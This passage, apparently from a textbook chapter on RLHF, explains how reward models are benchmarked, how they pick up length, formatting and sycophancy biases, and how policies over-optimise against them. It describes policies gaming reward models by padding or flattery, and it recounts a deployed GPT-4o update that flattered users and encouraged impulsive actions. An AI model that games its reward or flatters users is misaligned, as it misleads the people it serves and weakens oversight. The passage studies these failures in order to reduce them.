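Reward models often make the same mistakes as raters. If raters tend to choose the longer answer, the reward model learns to do the same. This shortcut also raises its accuracy on the hidden comparisons, because they come from the same raters and the same kinds of response as the training data. Accuracy also depends on how close in quality the two responses in each pair are, as the Llama 2 results showed, so figures from different test sets aren't comparable.

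### Benchmarks with a known right answer

Benchmark builders can avoid relying on raters' preferences by choosing responses that are demonstrably right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that hadn't appeared in earlier tests. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring model in the benchmark's paper.

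| Domain | Prompts | How the builders decided which responses were right | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Two language models judged each response and had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a rule, such as avoiding the letter *u* | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Most common answer, then a manual check | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and human review | 96.7 |
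| Staying on topic | 495 | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 |

Random guessing scores 25% in the first five domains. The right response has to beat three others, so a model that ranked each pair correctly 94% of the time, with independent mistakes, would pick the right response only 83% of the time.

The ties domain contains questions with several good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. It gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might push a policy more strongly towards always saying "red" than towards being correct.

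Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tried to separate substance from style. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response to most prompts, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger writer. The researchers then had GPT-4o produce three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt, which fall into three groups:

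- **Easy:** the right response is longer or more heavily formatted.
- **Normal:** both have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted.

In 2024, the best reward model averaged 70.1% across the three groups. By June 2026, the top scores were much higher. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench for its generative method with Qwen3.5-27B. It lists the 2025 Skywork model at 84.1% and 92.8%. Skill-RM's method did worse with a much larger Qwen model, scoring 82.9% and 84.2%, so a bigger judge isn't necessarily better.

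High scores can also come from quirks in a test's design. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) says that the original RewardBench is close to saturation and that its design favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. In all of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution puts the answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

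### Whether a higher benchmark score gives a better policy

Benchmark scores best predict how well a reward model chooses between finished responses. *RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it picked was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

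The researchers also trained policies on the scores of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged about 60. Raising a reward model's benchmark score within that range might therefore not improve the policy.

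Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, even if both descended from Llama 3.1. It also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy was training on. The researchers recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

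Results for other benchmarks are similarly mixed. Liu and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.55 with the performance of policies trained by PPO, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. They used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with a worse policy. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the paper introducing RMB, a benchmark covering 49 real-world scenarios, also found only a weak link between accuracy on pairs and the quality of the resulting model.

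### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this mismatch. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs them to be far enough apart.

Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, and two reward models both rank them correctly. One model scores them 1 and 0, and the other scores them 0.51 and 0.49. In the simplest algorithm, the push on each response is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score. For the better response, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with the first model and 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 with the second, which is fifty times weaker.

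Multiplying the scores by fifty would fix this example. But a reward model can use most of its range to separate fluent text from responses the policy almost never writes, such as gibberish, and leave only tiny gaps between the scores of responses the policy does write. Razin and colleagues therefore put reward models on a common scale and measure the *reward variance*, the spread of scores over the responses the current policy is likely to produce. They prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

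The result applies to the policy's true quality as well as its score, and it holds however accurate the reward model is. It also means no reward model is best for every policy, because the same reward model can give scores that vary widely across one policy's responses but little across another's.

To test this, the researchers trained five reward models, varying the share of comparisons that were between the policy's own responses. The other comparisons used responses written by other models, taken from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model called ArmoRM supplied all the labels and served as the true measure of quality. The researchers made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

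| Comparisons from the policy itself | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A policy based on Pythia 2.8B was then trained on each set of scores. The squeezed model had perfect accuracy but improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. Accuracy on other models' responses, which benchmarks usually measure, had a correlation of −0.51 with that gain. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

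These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to be an extreme case, so they can't be taken as typical. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy isn't always negatively related to improvement. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. In the first couple of passes, some learned scores worked better than ArmoRM's score, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the gain from learned scores levelled off sooner, and true quality could start to fall.

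In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had low accuracy but the highest variance for every policy tested. Training with it raised its own score the most, but the policies' true quality didn't rise to match. The best reward model differed from policy to policy.

None of this affects a developer who only picks the best of several finished responses, because that choice depends only on the order of the scores. Consistent with this, RewardBench 2 found that accuracy predicted the quality of selected responses much better than it predicted PPO results.

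The table also suggests collecting comparisons of the policy's own responses as a remedy. Increasing their share from 0 to 100% doubled the variance and raised accuracy on the policy's responses by 7.3 points. But it lowered accuracy on other models' responses by 13.2 points, so a developer who relied on an ordinary benchmark would have rejected the change.

### How a score picks up length and formatting

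A reward model can learn to favour long answers even if no rater cares about length. Suppose raters always choose the correct answer, and the correct answer is longer in 60% of pairs. A network that can't tell which answers are correct can lower its loss by scoring the longer one ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. As it learns to recognise the correct answer in some pairs, those pairs stop changing the weights, but the rest still reinforce the preference for length.

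Real datasets resemble this example. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues in which the longer response won 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turned this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

One RM-Bench example shows the effect on a single sentence. A correct description of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. With a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics added at the end, the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

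Across the whole benchmark, the best model of 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 89.0% of easy pairs, 74.7% of normal pairs and 46.6% of hard pairs. The facts were the same in all three groups, so style alone changed accuracy by 42 points. Accuracy on hard pairs was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. One would expect this if a model relies on style most when it can't judge the substance.

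The bias differs between models. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a policy trained with DPO whose probabilities can also serve as scores, was right on 57.5% of easy pairs and 69.4% of hard ones, so it seems to give higher scores to shorter or plainer answers.

These figures combine the effects of length and Markdown. Swapping the answer format in reWordBench isolates the effect of formatting, because the rest of each solution stays the same. The most affected model lost more than 20 points after this swap.

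### Removing a style bias

The easiest correction is to adjust for length when judging the results. Stiennon and colleagues did this in their 2020 work on summaries because the trained policy's summaries were longer than the summaries it was compared with. The adjustment lowered the policy's win rate against human-written reference summaries by about 5 points, to around 65%. Adjusting gives a fairer estimate of the policy's improvement, but it doesn't remove the bias from the reward model.

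Better training data has had the largest effect. The 2024 and 2025 Skywork models both start from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but the 2024 model averages 70.1% on RM-Bench and the 2025 model averages 92.8%. The older model learned from about 80,000 comparisons, and the newer one from 26 million carefully filtered ones. Because the amount of data also changed, these results don't show how much of the gain came from filtering.

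Developers can also have a reward model score correctness and verbosity separately, as NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does. Liu and colleagues checked whether its correctness score was independent of length. The score separated right answers from wrong ones on safety prompts, but scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily on mathematics and code, so scoring length separately hadn't made the correctness score reliable in those two areas.

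Another method, SteerRM, adjusts a trained reward model without retraining it. It finds internal features that respond to Markdown and suppresses them whenever the model scores a response. According to Wang, Donoway and Murfet, the main version raised accuracy on hard pairs by up to 10.3 points but lowered it on easy pairs by 5.5 points. The gain reached 13.2 points when its developers used RM-Bench responses to find the features.

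Their own method keeps the same comparisons but changes how much each one counts:

1. Train a reward model in the usual way.
2. Make many slightly different versions of it by adding random noise to its weights while keeping a good fit to the training data.
3. For each training pair, check whether the versions that fit this pair better also do better on RM-Bench's hard pairs and worse on its easy ones.
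4. Give more weight to pairs that pass this check and less to pairs that show the opposite pattern. If a weight comes out negative, swap the pair's labels.
5. Train a new reward model with these weights.

The quantity measured in step 3 is the pair's *susceptibility*,

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − *L*],

where φ is the loss on one group of benchmark pairs, ℓ is the loss on the training pair, *L* is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the noisy versions. A negative χ means that giving the training pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

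The researchers applied this to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 training pairs. About 5% of the pairs had their labels swapped. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| RM-Bench, normal pairs | 70.6 | 69.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| RM-Bench, average | 66.9 | 66.4 |
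| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 |

The new model relied much less on style, but it wasn't better at recognising correct answers. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy ones, and it dropped slightly on normal pairs, where style doesn't help. Most of the improvement on hard pairs was in chat, where accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. In code, it rose only from 29.1% to 29.4%.

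The reweighting also lowered accuracy on one kind of easy RM-Bench pair from 96.3% to 52.2%. The prompts in these pairs sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the right response is to answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which raters had rejected a short refusal. The method had given these pairs too little weight because their preferred responses were long. A version with separate targets for each domain gained 10.2 points on hard pairs and 1.7 on average, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

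Simply reweighting pairs by length did far worse. It overcorrected, making the model more accurate on hard pairs than on easy ones, and it lost more on RewardBench 2. The weights from the full method also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to reflect the data and not just one network. But the researchers used RM-Bench both to compute the weights and to test the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so independent tests might show a smaller gain.

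A reward model can also do well on standard benchmarks and still have biases that those benchmarks don't measure. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) makes this point about social bias using five reward models, including two that once led the original RewardBench.

### Sensitivity to rewording

A change that preserves the meaning, or affects both responses equally, shouldn't change which response scores higher. Wu and colleagues applied 28 such changes to the original RewardBench. Some were realistic, such as paraphrases, typos, and text converted to speech and back. Others were deliberately awkward, such as surrounding every text with ten quotation marks or adding the comment "bad" to each line of correct code.

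All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when the benchmark's text was changed, and some changes pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models and generative models had the same weakness. Among the seven scalar models, the most accurate one on the original text lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes, so the benchmark's ranking depended partly on its items' exact wording.

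To make a model more robust, the researchers trained it on paraphrases. They used rated responses, and the loss for one response was

loss = (*r* − *s*)² + α(*r* − *r*′)²,

where *s* is the human rating, *r* is the model's score for the original response, and *r*′ is its score for a paraphrase. The second term penalises any difference between the two scores, and α sets how strongly. The table gives accuracy before and after the 28 changes.

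| Type of prompt | Standard: original | Standard: changed | Paraphrase term: original | Paraphrase term: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The new model did worse on the original wording and better on the changed wording, except on safety prompts, where it did worse on both. Paraphrases were the only changes used in its training, but it became more robust to the other changes too. Just adding the paraphrases as extra training examples helped less.

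The researchers also used both reward models to choose among 64 responses and pick examples for further training. A judge model preferred the results from the more robust reward model in up to 59% of cases. So training for consistent scores can improve a policy even when it lowers accuracy on the standard test.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may prefer responses that tell them they are right, and a reward model can learn that preference. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states a common misconception, then compared the scores of replies that agreed with the user, replies that said only that the user was wrong, and replies that explained why.

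The reward model scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a full explanation above agreement, but for the most convincing misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Adding an explicit request for truthful answers to its input made its scores less sycophantic, which suggests that the model could often distinguish true answers from false ones but didn't give truth enough weight.

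A version of GPT-4o with this fault reached ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often marks a real mistake, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The company believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

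OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The trial users were much like the people whose ratings had supplied the new reward, so their approval couldn't reveal that the ratings were biased.

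OpenAI restored the earlier version and said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when other results were good. Its account gives no figures for how much each change in the update contributed to the sycophancy, so it supports the explanation about user ratings but doesn't prove it.

### How over-optimisation develops

A reward model's errors matter more as a policy trains on its scores. At the start, the policy produces text like the reward model's training data, and most score differences reflect real differences in quality. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common, including both good responses and ones that the reward model overrates.

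Suppose that a response's score is its quality plus an error, and that among the policy's responses the two are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Responses that score 2 then have an average quality of 1 and an average error of 1, so choosing responses with higher scores still improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

Quality starts to fall when exploiting the reward model's errors becomes an easier way to raise the score than improving the answers. For example, adding another paragraph or compliment is easier than correcting the last factual mistake. Like the summariser that learned to pad, the policy eventually produces text of a kind that no comparison covers.

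In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and had people compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. A little training against the reward model improved the summaries. With more training, the reward model predicted more wins, but people chose the policy's summaries less often. Eventually, the predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

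Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted formulas to such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and its scores served as the measure of true quality.

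They defined *d* as the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. When a reward model picks the best of *n* responses, the gain in true quality is about

*d*(α − β*d*),

and for reinforcement learning it is about

*d*(α − β ln *d*).

In both formulas, α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how quickly errors outweigh that improvement. The fitted values differ between the two methods and between reward models.

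If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for picking the best response, the gain in quality peaks at 1 when *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. The gain falls to 0.75 at *d* = 3 and to zero at *d* = 4. For reinforcement learning with α at 1 and β at 0.4, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when *d* = 4.5 and returns to zero at about *d* = 12.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimise noticeably sooner. The KL penalty didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model, so in this experiment it worked much like stopping training early.

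### What later work has confirmed and revised

Research from 2025 and 2026 still finds that quality can stall or fall as scores rise. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, this happened most readily with reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own. With more accurate reward models, the policy also usually reached a given level of true quality at a smaller KL divergence.

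The newer work also shows that the curve depends on more than the reward model's size and how far the policy has moved. Razin and colleagues found that the speed of the early gain depends on reward variance. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived depends on how many relevant comparisons the reward model was trained on, and a larger network can't raise it. PPO results in RewardBench 2 depended heavily on whether the reward model and the policy shared a starting point. Gao and colleagues started all their models from the GPT-3 series, so their curves couldn't show this effect.

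Collecting new comparisons is still the most direct remedy, as the Pong rallies and the simulations by Wolf and colleagues showed. Averaging several reward models also gives some protection.

Stopping early takes fewer resources, but the developer needs an independent test to tell when quality has peaked, because the reward model's score keeps rising. RewardBench 2 evaluated several saved versions of each PPO-trained policy on other tasks and reported the best one. Its results therefore already include the benefit of stopping at the right time, and a developer who kept the last version might do worse. The independent test also mustn't share the reward model's biases. If both favour long answers, padded text will score higher on both.

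### Training a new policy on the finished scores

In robotics, the policy and the reward model usually train together, and researchers judge the method by how well that policy performs. Even if it performs well, the reward model may be useless for training another policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They froze the reward model, used it to train a new policy from scratch, and measured that policy's performance by the true reward.

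One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with labels from a program that knew the true reward. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. More training made the original policy better, but new policies trained with its reward model did worse.

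The clips used in the comparisons suggest why. With 8 million steps, the original policy improved quickly, so nearly all the clips showed good running. The reward model learned to rank those clips but had few examples of the transition from flailing to running, which is where a new policy has to begin. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range. The problem didn't appear with the original policy because it had passed through the early stages while the reward model was still learning about them.

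In another test, a program moved between two rooms and earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy spent most of its time there, so the reward model had few comparisons from the outer room and sometimes gave places in it very high scores by mistake. Some policies trained from scratch on a single reward model did better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging made little difference to the original policy, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit.

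Both environments were simple, and longer training between comparisons did not cause the same failure in the two-room task, so McKinney and colleagues don't claim that averaging or shorter training will solve the problem in larger systems. They recommend that researchers routinely train new policies on a finished reward model, especially if they plan to reuse it with a different algorithm or network.
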